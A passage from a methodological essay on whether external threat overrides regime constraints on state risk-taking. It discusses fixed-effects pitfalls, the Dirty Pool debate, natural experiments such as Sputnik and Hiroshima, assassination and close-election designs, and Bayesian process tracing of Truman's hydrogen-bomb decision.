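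Suppose there are two democracies. The first has restless neighbours, so its threat level swings widely, with a variance of 9, but each unit of threat raises its risk-taking by only 2 points. The second is sheltered, with a variance of 1, but responds by 8 points per unit. Two autocracies each respond by 4 points. The pooled regression gives more weight to states whose threat varies more, so it puts the democratic response at:

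(9 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 10 = 2.6

This is 1.4 points below the autocracies' response, so democracies seem less responsive. The two-step method weights each state equally and gives a democratic response of 5 points, one point above the autocracies'. Muris and Wacker likewise found that the methods gave opposite signs for the interaction in two applications to real economic data.

They recommend the two-step method when states may differ in responsiveness for unmeasured reasons. The method requires threat to vary within every state, and its estimates for states with short records will be noisy. It also doesn't show that the regime causes the difference in responsiveness, which could be due to a confounder such as wealth.

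Countries that change regime create another problem. Giesselmann and Schmidt-Catran (2022) show in *Interactions in Fixed Effects Regression Models* that when both variables in an interaction change within a unit, the usual product term also reflects lasting differences between units. In a study of regime and threat, β₃ would then partly reflect comparisons between states, which the fixed effects were supposed to prevent. They prefer to subtract each unit's average from both variables before multiplying them.

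Fixed effects also assume that a state's lasting features matter equally in every year. That is doubtful over a century in which railways changed how quickly an army could cross a land border. The newer models in *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects* (2025) let the influence of these features vary over time, but they need a long record for each state.

### First moves and whole crises

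The gap between regimes may also depend on how long a government has been under pressure. *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* (Boyer and Trumbore 2000) examines 895 cases of states in foreign-policy crises to see how domestic factors related to the use and extent of violence in democracies and other regimes.

Democracies behaved much like other states in many respects. Boyer and Trumbore attribute this to action and reaction, meaning that the event that triggered the crisis drove every regime's response and suppressed the differences between regimes, at least in the early stages. They did find differences when they looked at the crisis as a whole.

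A researcher who recorded only first moves could therefore find support for the override claim in crises where recording every move would show a regime effect. One plausible reason is that limits on a leader take time to work. A cabinet or party committee can do little about an order given within hours of an attack, but it can object to the next step. If so, short warning times would shrink the regime gap even when the threat is no greater, and researchers should measure warning time separately from the size of the threat.

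But the same pattern could appear even if the first shock suppressed nothing. Suppose a crisis has five steps, and at each step democracies have a 10% chance of using violence and other states have a 13% chance. At the first step the gap is 3 percentage points, which a study of 300 democracies and 595 other states would probably fail to detect. Over all five steps, 41% of democracies and 50% of the others would use violence at least once. The study would probably detect that 9-point gap, even though the effect of regime was the same at every step.

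To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare how regimes responded to the same kind of move by an opponent at each step. If the gap per decision grows as the crisis continues, the initial shock probably suppressed it. But every case in the data is already a crisis, so the test can only compare early and late decisions under pressure, not decisions under pressure with those made in calm periods.

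Yearly data, by contrast, can miss fast reactions. A government may respond to a threat within days, but its budget may not change until the following year. Von Hagen-Jamar's regression can show how spending adjusted over years, but not whether democracies and autocracies reacted alike in the first weeks.

### The "Dirty Pool" dispute

In 2001, researchers disputed in the journal *International Organization* whether studies of conflict should use fixed effects at all. In *Dirty Pool*, Green, Kim and Yoon (2001) objected to pooling many pairs of states over many years as if the pairs differed only in the variables that researchers had measured. (This is Soo Yeon Kim, not the Nam Kyu Kim who studied military regimes.) When they used fixed effects to give each pair its own baseline, the well-known association between democracy and fewer militarized disputes disappeared.

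Even after accounting for borders, trade, alliances and regimes, most people would expect more conflict between Iran and Iraq than between the United States and Mexico. If old hostility between two states also makes democracy less likely, it confounds the estimated effect of regime type on conflict. A fixed effect for each pair of states removes the influence of any such hostility that stays constant, even if nobody can measure it.

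*Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water* (Beck and Katz 2001) called the resulting conclusion about democracy "simply nonsense". A yes-or-no model with fixed effects explains a pair of states that never fights by giving it an extremely low baseline, so the pair's democracy, trade and alliances have no influence on the estimates. *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety* (King 2001) reports that this happened to 2,877 of the 3,075 pairs. Of the remaining 198, 116 had only one dispute.

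Beck and Katz compare this to a hypothetical study in which 10% of people without a gene and 50% of people with it develop cancer. If a researcher gives every person a separate baseline, those who stay healthy drop out of the analysis. Everybody left has cancer, so the gene seems to make no difference.

The analogy is somewhat unfair, because a person's genes never change but some countries become democracies. Green and colleagues could reply that a pair that has always been peaceful and democratic cannot show whether democracy made it peaceful. That is a good reason not to rely on such pairs alone, but excluding them all discards most of what we know about peace.

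Oneal and Russett replied in *Clear and Clean* (2001) that the period covered in *Dirty Pool*, 1951 to 1992, was too short to contain much change in democracy or conflict. They extended the data back to the 1880s and found that democracy still reduced conflict even with fixed effects, though they had serious reservations about that method.

King, whom the journal asked to sort out the competing claims, put the results on a common scale. They show how many times as likely a dispute became when the democracy score fell from 5 to −5 on the Polity scale:

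| Period | One common baseline | A baseline for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1992 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1885–1992 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1951–1965 | – | 0.9 |
| 1965–1985 | – | 0.8 |
| 1985–1992 | – | 6.0 |

The last three rows come from King's own analyses with Langche Zeng. Democracy made no clear difference in the tensest decades of the Cold War and a large one as the Soviet threat faded, which a supporter of the override claim might cite as evidence. But much else changed after 1985, including the regimes of many countries, and King found that the estimates with a common baseline were much more stable over time. The measure also covers the regimes of both states in a pair, so it does not estimate the regime gap.

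King concluded that *Dirty Pool* had identified a serious problem, but that its fixed-effects method did not adequately solve it. The best remedy would be to measure the missing factor, such as historical hostility. King also pointed out that the fixed-effects model can only show how many times as likely a dispute becomes, not the change in percentage points.

For the override claim, this is a severe limitation. Suppose 100 constrained and 100 unconstrained states each make one decision under low pressure and one under high pressure, independently and at the rates in the invented table. A fixed-effects model for yes-or-no outcomes uses only the states that gambled once:

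| | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Never gambled (drop out) | 54 | 36 |
| Gambled both times (drop out) | 4 | 11 |
| Gambled only under high pressure | 36 | 44 |
| Gambled only under low pressure | 6 | 9 |

Pressure multiplies the odds of a gamble by 36/6, or 6, among constrained states and by 44/9, or about 4.9, among unconstrained states. The interaction is the logarithm of 4.9/6, about −0.20, which is correct on the log-odds scale. But the model cannot show that the gap widened from 10 to 15 percentage points. It also drops the states that never gambled, which are the clearest examples of restraint.

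Outcomes such as spending mostly avoid this problem, because every state's budget changes from year to year, so no state drops out. But Beck and Katz warn that a variable that changes as slowly as democracy is hard to separate from a country's baseline. They suggest a random-coefficients model, which lets both the baseline and the response to threat vary between states and relates those differences to other variables, such as regime. Unlike the two-step method, the standard form of this model assumes that any differences in responsiveness those variables don't explain are unrelated to how threatened each state is.

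### When threat changes along with the state

State fixed effects remove only influences that stay constant over time, so they cannot correct for a government that raises its own threat level. Prussia's rivalry with Austria grew more dangerous in the 1860s partly because Bismarck wanted to expel Austria from German affairs. A yearly threat score would rise before the war of 1866, and Prussia's preparations would look like a response to that threat, even though the threat and the preparations came from the same plan.

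Measuring threat a year earlier doesn't solve this if the government made its plan two years earlier. Changes that began with the rival, such as economic growth or army reform, are safer to use. Even these need checking, since the rival may be arming against the state under study.

Threat may also change a state's regime. Karreth, Tir and Gibler argue in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals* that a threat to a country's territory can end its democracy. If the weakest democracies collapse as threat rises, the democracies left in the high-threat data will be those with the strongest limits on their leaders. The gap could then seem to widen under threat only because the set of democracies has changed. A researcher can test for this by classifying each state by its regime before the threat rose and checking whether the gap still widens.

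### Changing the regime while the threat stays the same

The reverse comparison follows a country through a change of regime while its external situation stays much the same. It estimates the regime gap at one level of threat. Fixed effects remove that gap for states with stable regimes. If enough countries changed regime in safe conditions and enough others in dangerous ones, comparing the two groups would also show whether the gap changes with threat.

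Blum's study of new democracies comes close to this design. It compares them with countries such as the United States and Canada, which also cut defence spending after the Cold War but whose regimes hardly changed. This helps remove the effect of the fall in threat that all these countries shared. In Blum's models, the immediate reductions of 10% and 20% in new democracies grow over time to about 30% and more than 50%.

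Southern Europe and Latin America mostly democratized while the Cold War continued, and eastern Europe as it ended. If the end of the Soviet threat, rather than democratization, caused the lower spending, then spending should have fallen much more in eastern Europe than in the other two regions. Blum found no sign that the effect differed between regions, which is some evidence against that explanation. However, the regional estimates may be too imprecise to detect a moderate difference.

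Blum obtained the higher figure, 20%, by using the spread of democracy through a region to predict when each country would democratize. This method works only if democracy in neighbouring countries affects a country's defence spending solely by changing that country's own regime. But Blum also suggests that democracies may be less threatening to others. If so, a country whose neighbours became democracies could spend less on defence because it was safer, and the estimate would mix the effect of regime with the effect of lower pressure.

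Individual transitions can also break the assumption that threat stays steady. Portugal's new rulers ended its colonial wars after the 1974 revolution, so the change of regime removed a major reason for military spending. Argentina's generals gave up power after losing the Falklands War, a defeat that would have weakened the army's case for funding under any successor. Spain after Franco's death in 1975 is a better case because the external threat it faced changed less, but it joined NATO in 1982, so the useful comparison covers only a few years.

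Taiwan became more democratic as the threat from China grew. If pressure had overridden regime, Taiwan should have responded to China's military build-up much as other threatened states do. *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates* reports that existing theories predict bargaining, arming or finding allies, but that Taiwan's leaders did none of these for most of the two decades before 2015. Defence spending fell while pressure was pushing it up, so pressure cannot explain the fall. Democracy may explain it, but so may the hope that the United States would intervene, and there was no autocratic Taiwan facing the same build-up to compare it with.

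## Natural experiments: a rival's surprise breakthrough and sudden leadership change

A government's own actions can increase the threat it faces, as Prussia's did before the war of 1866, which makes it hard to tell whether the threat changed the government's behaviour. A rival's surprise breakthrough avoids much of this problem because the pressure rises on a date the government did not choose, while its leader and institutions stay the same. If the government behaves differently soon afterwards, pressure is a likely cause. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 is a well-documented example, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 may have been similar shocks in AI.

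### From a date to an estimate

A study of a surprise has five steps:

1. Use documents written before the event to show who expected it.
2. Choose the outcomes and the time window before looking at the results.
3. Project how each outcome would have developed if its earlier trend had continued.
4. Compare the departure from that trend with the departure in states that the breakthrough threatened less.
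5. Repeat the analysis with placebo dates, when nothing important happened, and with placebo outcomes, which the breakthrough should not affect.

The third and fourth steps give the estimate:

effect = (observed − projected) in the exposed state − (observed − projected) in less exposed states

Suppose a country's engineers skipped a required check on 10% of rocket launches two years before a rival's breakthrough, 15% the year before and 35% the year after. The earlier trend projects 20% for the year after, so the excess is 15 percentage points. If less exposed countries were 4 points above their own trend, perhaps because engineers were scarce everywhere, the estimated effect of the breakthrough is 11 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 20. If the same method also finds an 11-point effect a year before the breakthrough, or in road bridge inspections, it is measuring something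 other than the effect of the breakthrough.

The time window for Sputnik is difficult to choose. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, a chapter from the history of the American satellite project, quotes a Newsweek correspondent in Boston who reported "massive indifference" the day after the launch. Public alarm took several days to build. But the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite on 3 November, and an American rocket exploded in front of the world's press on 6 December. Researchers can therefore observe the effect of the first satellite alone for only about thirty days. A study of slower outcomes, such as budgets, has to treat the whole autumn as one shock. Even then, the start date is unclear, because the Soviet government had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile on 26 August.

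A comparison group is also hard to find. No third country was close to launching a satellite in 1957, and America's allies depended on its protection, so the Soviet launch affected them too. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told the National Security Council (1957) that even the best of them needed assurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States. A researcher could compare American defence spending with that of neutral countries such as Sweden, but could not do the same for launch schedules or safety checks.

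### What officials knew before Sputnik

The launch surprised American voters much more than their government. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace the warnings through the files of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In December 1955 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. By March 1957 a new estimate had moved the date to 1957. The CIA published the article in its own journal and has an interest in showing that it gave good warning, but the documents quoted in the article date from before the launch.

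The launch date was much less certain. In July 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that the evidence was too thin to say when a launch was probable. Later that month the agency had a report of a Soviet scientist promising a launch in September or October. A CIA review in 1958 conceded that analysts had predicted only that the Soviets could launch a satellite, not that they would.

Officials still learned something from the launch itself. Dulles told the National Security Council on 10 October that it had not come as a surprise, though Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the same meeting that Soviet long-range rocketry was even more advanced than the government had believed. But photographs from U-2 spy planes had persuaded President Eisenhower that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles, and he told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

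If Eisenhower felt little extra danger from abroad, his calm is weak evidence that constrained leaders resist systemic pressure. Most of the new pressure on him came from Congress, the newspapers and voters, who had not seen the intelligence. A dictator who controlled the press could have avoided much of it. A study of Sputnik therefore estimates how a rival's breakthrough affects a country with elections and a free press, and part of that effect comes from the leader's accountability at home.

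### Budgets, agencies and launch dates

Sputnik changed the defence budget less than the public alarm would suggest. *JCS and National Policy*, an official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, shows that by June 1957 Eisenhower had decided not to ask for more than $39 billion a year in defence funds for the rest of his term. The Defense Department's total obligational authority, the amount it could commit to spend, rose 2.4% from $41.1 billion in fiscal year 1958 to $42.1 billion in 1959, then fell 4.5% to $40.2 billion in 1960. Fiscal 1958 is an imperfect baseline because it ran from July 1957 to June 1958 and so includes the launch. The government did move money towards missiles, but a review of basic security policy in the spring of 1958 left military strategy largely unchanged.

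Congress, the elected body that could restrain the president, was pushing him to do more. *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles* (The Press, 1958) reported that in January 1958 Senator Gordon Allott predicted Congress would vote more defence money "than can be spent intelligently".

The satellite programme changed faster. In 1955 the government had chosen Vanguard, a new rocket developed by the Naval Research Laboratory, over an Army proposal based on an existing missile. The table uses NASA's chapter and its sequel, *Success-and After*, to compare the plans before Sputnik with what followed.

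| Outcome | Position before 4 October 1957 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite teams | Vanguard only; the Defense Department had twice refused the Army a backup programme | Eisenhower ordered an Army backup on 8 October; the department announced it on 8 November |
| First American satellite in orbit | Possible in December 1957, on a Vanguard test rocket | The Army's Explorer I, on 31 January 1958 |
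| First fully instrumented Vanguard satellite | Planned for March 1958 | Attempted on 28 April 1958, without success |
| Space agencies | No separate agency | The Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958 and NASA in October 1958 |

*Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (Shanahan, 2014) argues that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to Sputnik. Records from the week after the launch partly support this. When an official asked the National Security Council to plan to win the next big breakthrough, Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field, and told everyone present to stand by the existing satellite plan. But the Army programme is hard to explain without Sputnik, since Eisenhower approved within four days what his Defense Department had refused twice. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he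 said at a later meeting that both satellite programmes should have the highest priority rating.

This extra effort may have reduced the risk of failure. George Trimble, a vice president of the Martin Company, which built Vanguard, said three failures in seven tries were normal for such rockets. If that rate applied to both teams and their failures were independent, the chance that both would fail on their first attempt was (3/7)², or 18%, compared with 43% for one team alone. The Army's backup missile had also flown before and was better tested than Vanguard.

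Vanguard's schedule shows why a researcher should project the trend instead of relying on the plan. The first complete Vanguard rocket, TV-3, flew on 6 December 1957, in the month planned, but Sputnik may still have hurried it, because earlier Vanguard rockets had run late. In July, the Navy's head of research expected the previous one, TV-2, to fly at the end of August at the earliest, and it flew on 23 October. A similar delay of eight weeks would have moved TV-3 to early February. Sputnik may therefore have prevented a two-month delay by making it unacceptable to miss the date, although a single earlier delay is very weak evidence of a trend.

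### Safety margins and the December explosion

The strongest evidence that Sputnik increased risk concerns the combustion chamber in TV-3's second stage. The engineers had made it of aluminium to save weight, and in ground tests four such chambers leaked after 240, 278, 327 and 364 seconds of firing. They found that a tungsten carbide coating was the best available remedy, and in October the managers required it from TV-5 onwards. Jim Bridger, who was in charge of the vehicle, wanted it on TV-3 as well, but according to NASA's history, the accelerated schedule after Sputnik left no time.

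The uncoated chamber had already fired for 50 seconds in tests and needed to fire for another 150 in flight, for a total of 200. The earliest leak had come at 240 seconds, and the engineers had hoped for a lifetime of 540. The managers knew of a safer option but launched without it to keep the date, so this case closely fits the definition of risk-taking.

Yet the project had been giving up safety margins before Sputnik. In the summer of 1957, the Martin Company asked to ship TV-2 to the launch site before its faulty systems were fixed. NASA quotes the project director, John Hagen, as agreeing to accept "an unaccepted, incompletely developed vehicle" although this violated sound principles of operation. He saw no other chance of keeping to the schedule. The project already had a deadline because the United States had promised a satellite by the end of 1958 as part of an international scientific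 programme. A placebo test with June 1957 as the date of the shock would therefore show a loss of safety margin then too.

The crew still applied its safety limits in December. The field manager, Dan Mazur, called off the first attempt to launch TV-3 after eighteen hours because of a frozen valve, an exhausted crew and strong winds at high altitude. On 6 December the maximum safe wind at ground level was 17 miles per hour. About fifty minutes before launch the wind was 16, with gusts up to 22. A later reading of 15 knots (about 17 miles per hour) was almost exactly at the limit, and Mazur went ahead because the wind was falling.

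TV-3 rose about four feet, lost thrust and exploded. The Martin Company blamed low pressure in the fuel tank. General Electric, which built the first-stage engine, blamed a loose fuel-line connection and said Martin's workers had been using the lines as ladders. Neither explanation involves the uncoated chamber, which was in a stage that never fired, so the explosion is not evidence that the missing coating was dangerous. Leaving it off would have been just as much of a gamble if TV-3 had reached orbit.

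It is also unclear how much the government had changed the flight's purpose. In NASA's account, TV-3 was a test of the rocket, and a satellite in orbit would have been a bonus. The White House announced on 9 October that TV-3 would carry a small satellite in December, reporters took this as a promise to reach orbit, and the project's managers felt bound by it. But American Spacecraft's *Vanguard Flight Summary* lists orbiting the satellite among the flight's primary aims. If that was the aim all along, the announcement mainly meant that more people were watching when the flight failed.

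The Army team faced the same national pressure but waited for better weather. Its commander, General John Medaris, twice postponed Explorer I because of high-altitude winds, although he had to hand the launch range back to Vanguard within days. He launched on 31 January only after his engineers judged that the rocket could withstand the wind. Medaris had kept the date from the press until the day before, which made it easier to wait. In the two teams, Sputnik produced a large increase in effort and perhaps a small loss of safety margin on an unmanned rocket. Both effects fall far short of the grave risks that the override claim concerns.

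### Hiroshima as the matching shock

Even a perfect study of Sputnik would estimate only the effect of pressure on one constrained regime. In the invented table, pressure raises that regime's risk by 30 points, from 10% to 40%. An unconstrained regime starts at 20%. If the same shock raised its risk by 20 points, both regimes would reach 40% and the gap between them would vanish. If the shock raised its risk by 35 points, as in the table, the gap would widen from 10 points to 15. A researcher would need to study a similar shock to an unconstrained regime to distinguish these possibilities.

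The American atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 looks like a candidate for this kind of natural experiment. On 20 August, Stalin's government set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. No election or other regular procedure could have removed Stalin from power.

Stalin, like Eisenhower, had advance warning. A small Soviet bomb project had existed since 1943, and spies inside the American programme were passing it information. In June 1945 one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, handed over a description of the plutonium bomb. In July President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin therefore already knew about the American project when Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it. The two cases match fairly well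 in this respect, since both leaders knew roughly what the rival could do but not when it would do it.

Espionage is a bigger problem for measuring the response. Ryan and Keeley note that secrets stolen from Los Alamos helped the Soviet Union test its first bomb in 1949, earlier than Americans had expected. The speed of the programme after Hiroshima thus reflects stolen designs as well as pressure. A researcher could avoid this problem by studying only the decision of August 1945 and the resources behind it.

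But the trend before that decision is also hard to project. Germany's defeat in May had freed Soviet money and scientists for other work and given the Soviet Union access to German uranium. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, five days before the decree. The end of the war might have led to a large expansion of the bomb project even if the United States had kept its weapon secret. The bombing of Hiroshima and the surrender announcement were only nine days apart, so no choice of time window can separate their effects.

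The shocks also differed greatly in size. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union faced a rival that could destroy a city with one bomb, and it had no such weapon itself. Sputnik suggested that the Soviet Union might soon have better missiles than the United States, which already had a large nuclear force. If Stalin reacted more strongly than Eisenhower, the greater danger would be enough to explain the difference.

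The crash programme was not necessarily a gamble. Soviet leaders copied the American plutonium design for their first test because they knew it worked, although their own scientists had a lighter one in mind. The plutonium plant in the Urals is a clearer example of risk-taking. Its workers received heavy doses of radiation, and from 1949 it discharged highly radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers used for drinking water. The American plant at Hanford released radioactive material too, so a fair comparison would need doses and discharges per kilogram of plutonium at both plants, and evidence of what each government knew about the harm.

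Hiroshima is therefore a poor match for Sputnik. The first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, which led to the American hydrogen bomb decision, matches Hiroshima better in size and kind. But any such pair includes only one country of each regime type, and the United States and the Soviet Union differed in wealth, wartime losses and many other ways, as well as in who could remove the leader.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

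Chance can also change a government from within while its rivals stay the same. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compares countries where an assassin killed the national leader with countries where the attempt failed. Attempts are more common in times of crisis, so comparing countries with and without them would be misleading. But once somebody has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies depends heavily on luck. In 1939, bad weather stopped Hitler from flying, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train, 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there.

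Jones and Olken searched newspapers for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of these, and 59 leaders died. To check that success was close to random, they compared successful and failed attacks on eight characteristics from the year before the attack, including democracy, war and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, which could easily happen by chance with eight comparisons. They also accounted for the type of weapon, since attacks with guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and attacks with explosives only 7%.

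| Outcome | Effect of a successful attempt compared with a failed one |
|---|---|
| An autocracy becomes democratic by the next year | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Later leaders of an autocracy take over lawfully | 19 percentage points more likely |
| Institutions in a democracy | No change |
| A new war begins | No detectable effect |
| A moderate conflict intensifies (since 1946) | 33 percentage points more likely |
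| An intense war continues | 25 percentage points less likely |

The findings on ongoing wars are statistically weak. Two tests gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.13 for moderate conflicts, and 0.08 and 0.13 for intense wars. Both groups include civil wars, which may not involve a foreign rival.

The result for new wars is the most relevant to state risk-taking, but it cannot rule out a large effect. Suppose 5% of countries entered a new war in the year after a failed assassination attempt. With 59 deaths and 192 survivals, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5% rate. Jones and Olken suggest that, taken literally, the finding means the First World War might have begun even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. But an average this imprecise is weak evidence about any one crisis, and the archduke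 is not in their data because he was not a national leader.

Another problem is that every successful assassination in the study replaces the leader, and some also change the regime. Suppose killing an autocrat reduced the chance of a new war by 2 percentage points. Since it also made democracy 13 points more likely, a researcher might divide 2 by 0.13 and conclude that democracy reduces the chance of war by about 15 points. That would be correct only if the assassination affected war solely through democracy. If the new autocrat was more cautious than the old one, the whole 2 points could be due to the change of leader.

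We learn more about regimes by comparing autocracies with democracies. Killing an autocrat often changed the country's institutions, while killing a democratic leader did not, as we would expect if unconstrained leaders personally hold their systems together. But wealth or some other difference between the countries could explain part of this contrast, because chance determined only which leaders died, not which countries were autocracies.

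### Close elections

*Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019) uses another source of luck, very close presidential elections, to study whether leaders from certain parties are more likely to enter military conflicts. Simply comparing parties would be misleading because voters may choose right-wing leaders when the world is dangerous. But a country where a party's candidate won 50.5% of the vote should on average resemble one where such a candidate won 49.5%, including in the threats it faced, so a difference in later conflict is probably due to who won.

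This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if a party can control the result precisely, for example by adding just enough false votes. Researchers check for this by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers before the election. If the winners had already been in more disputes, luck did not decide who won.

In *Leader age and international conflict* (2024), Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager applied the method to candidates' ages. They concluded that individuals play an important role in world politics, and that their sample was fairly representative of democracies. But the winner and loser of an election would have governed under the same constitution, with the same legislature, and the same voters could have removed either one. Because the method holds the regime constant, it can estimate the effect of a leader or party but not the regime gap.

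Leader effects still matter when we compare regimes using a few famous cases. Suppose that within each type of regime, leaders' chances of choosing a risky option have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If we pick one leader from each type, the difference between their chances will have a standard deviation of about 14 points even if the regime has no effect. That is nearly as large as the 15-point regime gap under high pressure in the invented table. A difference in risk-taking between Eisenhower and Stalin could therefore come mostly from the two men rather than their regimes.

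Close elections could also test whether a dangerous rival forces every leader towards the same policy. If it does, who wins should matter less in threatened countries than in safe ones. A smaller difference under threat would suggest that pressure overrides party or personality, though a weak restraint on all leaders could still have a large effect that this comparison does not measure.

Estimating the effect of regime in the same way would require the political rules themselves to be set by chance. Close referendums on executive power are the nearest equivalent. In 2017, Turkish voters approved a much stronger presidency by 51.4% to 48.6%, but President Erdoğan already held much of that power in practice. There have also been too few such votes to compare narrow wins with narrow defeats.

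## Tracing decisions through documents

In process tracing, the researcher takes a single decision and tests rival explanations of it against detailed evidence of how the government reached it. The method does not require a chance event such as a failed assassination or a very close vote. It supports a judgement about that decision but cannot show how often such governments take risks.

### How much one document is worth

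The researcher first states the explanations so that only one can be true. "Pressure caused it" and "the regime caused it" can both be true, because a rival's advance may alarm voters, who then push a president to act. Collier (2019) also notes in *2019 Addendum* that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. The researcher can instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the president would have gone ahead even if nobody at home could have punished him for waiting. If he would have, and had no other motive, pressure was sufficient. If not, the regime was necessary, although pressure may have been necessary too.

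Before searching the archive, the researcher lists the documents that should exist if each explanation is true. Otherwise, almost any document can seem to fit the favoured explanation. The search should cover the files of people who opposed the decision as well as those who supported it. The researcher then weighs each document by how much more likely it is to exist under one explanation than the other.

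Suppose both answers seem equally likely at first. The researcher finds the minutes of a private meeting at which the president discussed only the rival's progress before giving the order. Such minutes might have a 60% chance of turning up if pressure was sufficient and a 20% chance if the regime was necessary. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of these chances:

new odds = old odds × (60% / 20%) = 1 × 3

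The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of pressure, a probability of 75%. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations does not change the odds, however vivid it is.

Suppose an ambassador's cable describes the same meeting. If it were independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 9 to 1. But if the ambassador copied the minutes, the cable would match them whichever answer is true, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If the ambassador also spoke to somebody who was there, the cable might add a little. For example, if, given the minutes, the chance of getting this cable is 80% under the favored answer and 60% under the other, the odds rise to 4 to 1.

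The percentages are judgements, and two historians may disagree about them, but writing them down shows where they disagree. A critic who thinks the minutes had a 40% chance of existing even if the regime was necessary would get odds of only 1.5 to 1. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) reworks an earlier study of taxes on economic elites, using explicit probabilities instead of the looser tests that most process tracers use.

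### Van Evera's four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera devised those tests, which sort evidence by what finding it, or not finding it, would show. Each test corresponds to a different pair of percentages. The figures below are invented, and the odds start at 1 to 1.

| Test | Chance of the find if pressure was sufficient | Chance if the regime was necessary | Odds for pressure if the find turns up | Odds for pressure if it doesn't |
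|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 to 1 | 1 to 20 |

An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. If pressure drove a decision, the leader must have heard about the rival's advance beforehand. A smoking gun nearly proves an explanation, but its absence means little, because most true explanations leave no such trace. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, gives the example of a murder suspect found with a recently fired gun. It also notes that doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rarely available in practice. Mahoney adds that a hoop or smoking-gun test whose result is in real doubt becomes a straw in the wind, which is only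 weak evidence for or against an explanation.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super". Hewlett and Duncan follow the argument between those dates almost day by day in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons).

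The Commission's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort to build the weapon. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing it within five years, but that the weapon could have unlimited power and would carry the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge to renounce it, because they thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

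The five commissioners were divided in their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal 1949). The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two others recommended against developing the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to develop the weapon if that failed and the military agreed.

Three arguments for building the Super prevailed. The first was that American restraint would not stop the Soviet Union, so the choice was between both countries having the weapon and only the Soviet Union having it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that sole Soviet possession "would be intolerable". The advisers also doubted that American actions would affect Soviet behaviour, but they concluded from this that building the bomb would deter nobody.

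The second argument was about retaliation. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, calculated that about 143 ordinary atomic bombs would be needed to match one hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He warned Truman that America's whole stockpile might therefore be too small to answer an attack with a few of the new weapons. He also saw little use in detecting a Soviet test if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up.

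The third was that the first step was modest. By January the Joint Chiefs were saying they saw no need for a crash programme, only for an immediate study of whether the weapon could work. A State Department paper estimated that such a study would take up to three years and not seriously disrupt existing weapons work.

Each side thus regarded the other's policy as the gamble, which makes it hard to say whether building the bomb was risk-taking. The narrower decision to go ahead before reviewing national policy is easier to judge. The State Department paper recommended putting off any decision on producing the weapon in quantity until the government had completed a full study of national policy. On the morning of 31 January, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had that clause removed. Lilienthal pleaded for an inquiry into the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction before the president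 committed himself. Truman heard him for a few minutes, then approved the project. He ordered a review of national objectives the same day, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, but he had already made the decision it might have informed.

### Which finds separate the explanations

The Soviet test made the hydrogen bomb programme urgent, and with less pressure it would almost certainly have moved more slowly. According to McMahon, the Commission's plans before the test envisaged a hydrogen bomb by about 1958, and nobody in authority had objected. John Manley, the advisers' executive secretary, claimed that military leaders had seen no need for the weapon before 23 September, the day Truman announced the Soviet test.

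It is harder to tell whether systemic pressure was sufficient. If it was, Truman would have gone ahead in January, without the wider review, even if neither Congress nor the voters could have punished him for waiting.

| Find | If pressure was sufficient | If the regime was necessary |
|---|---|---|
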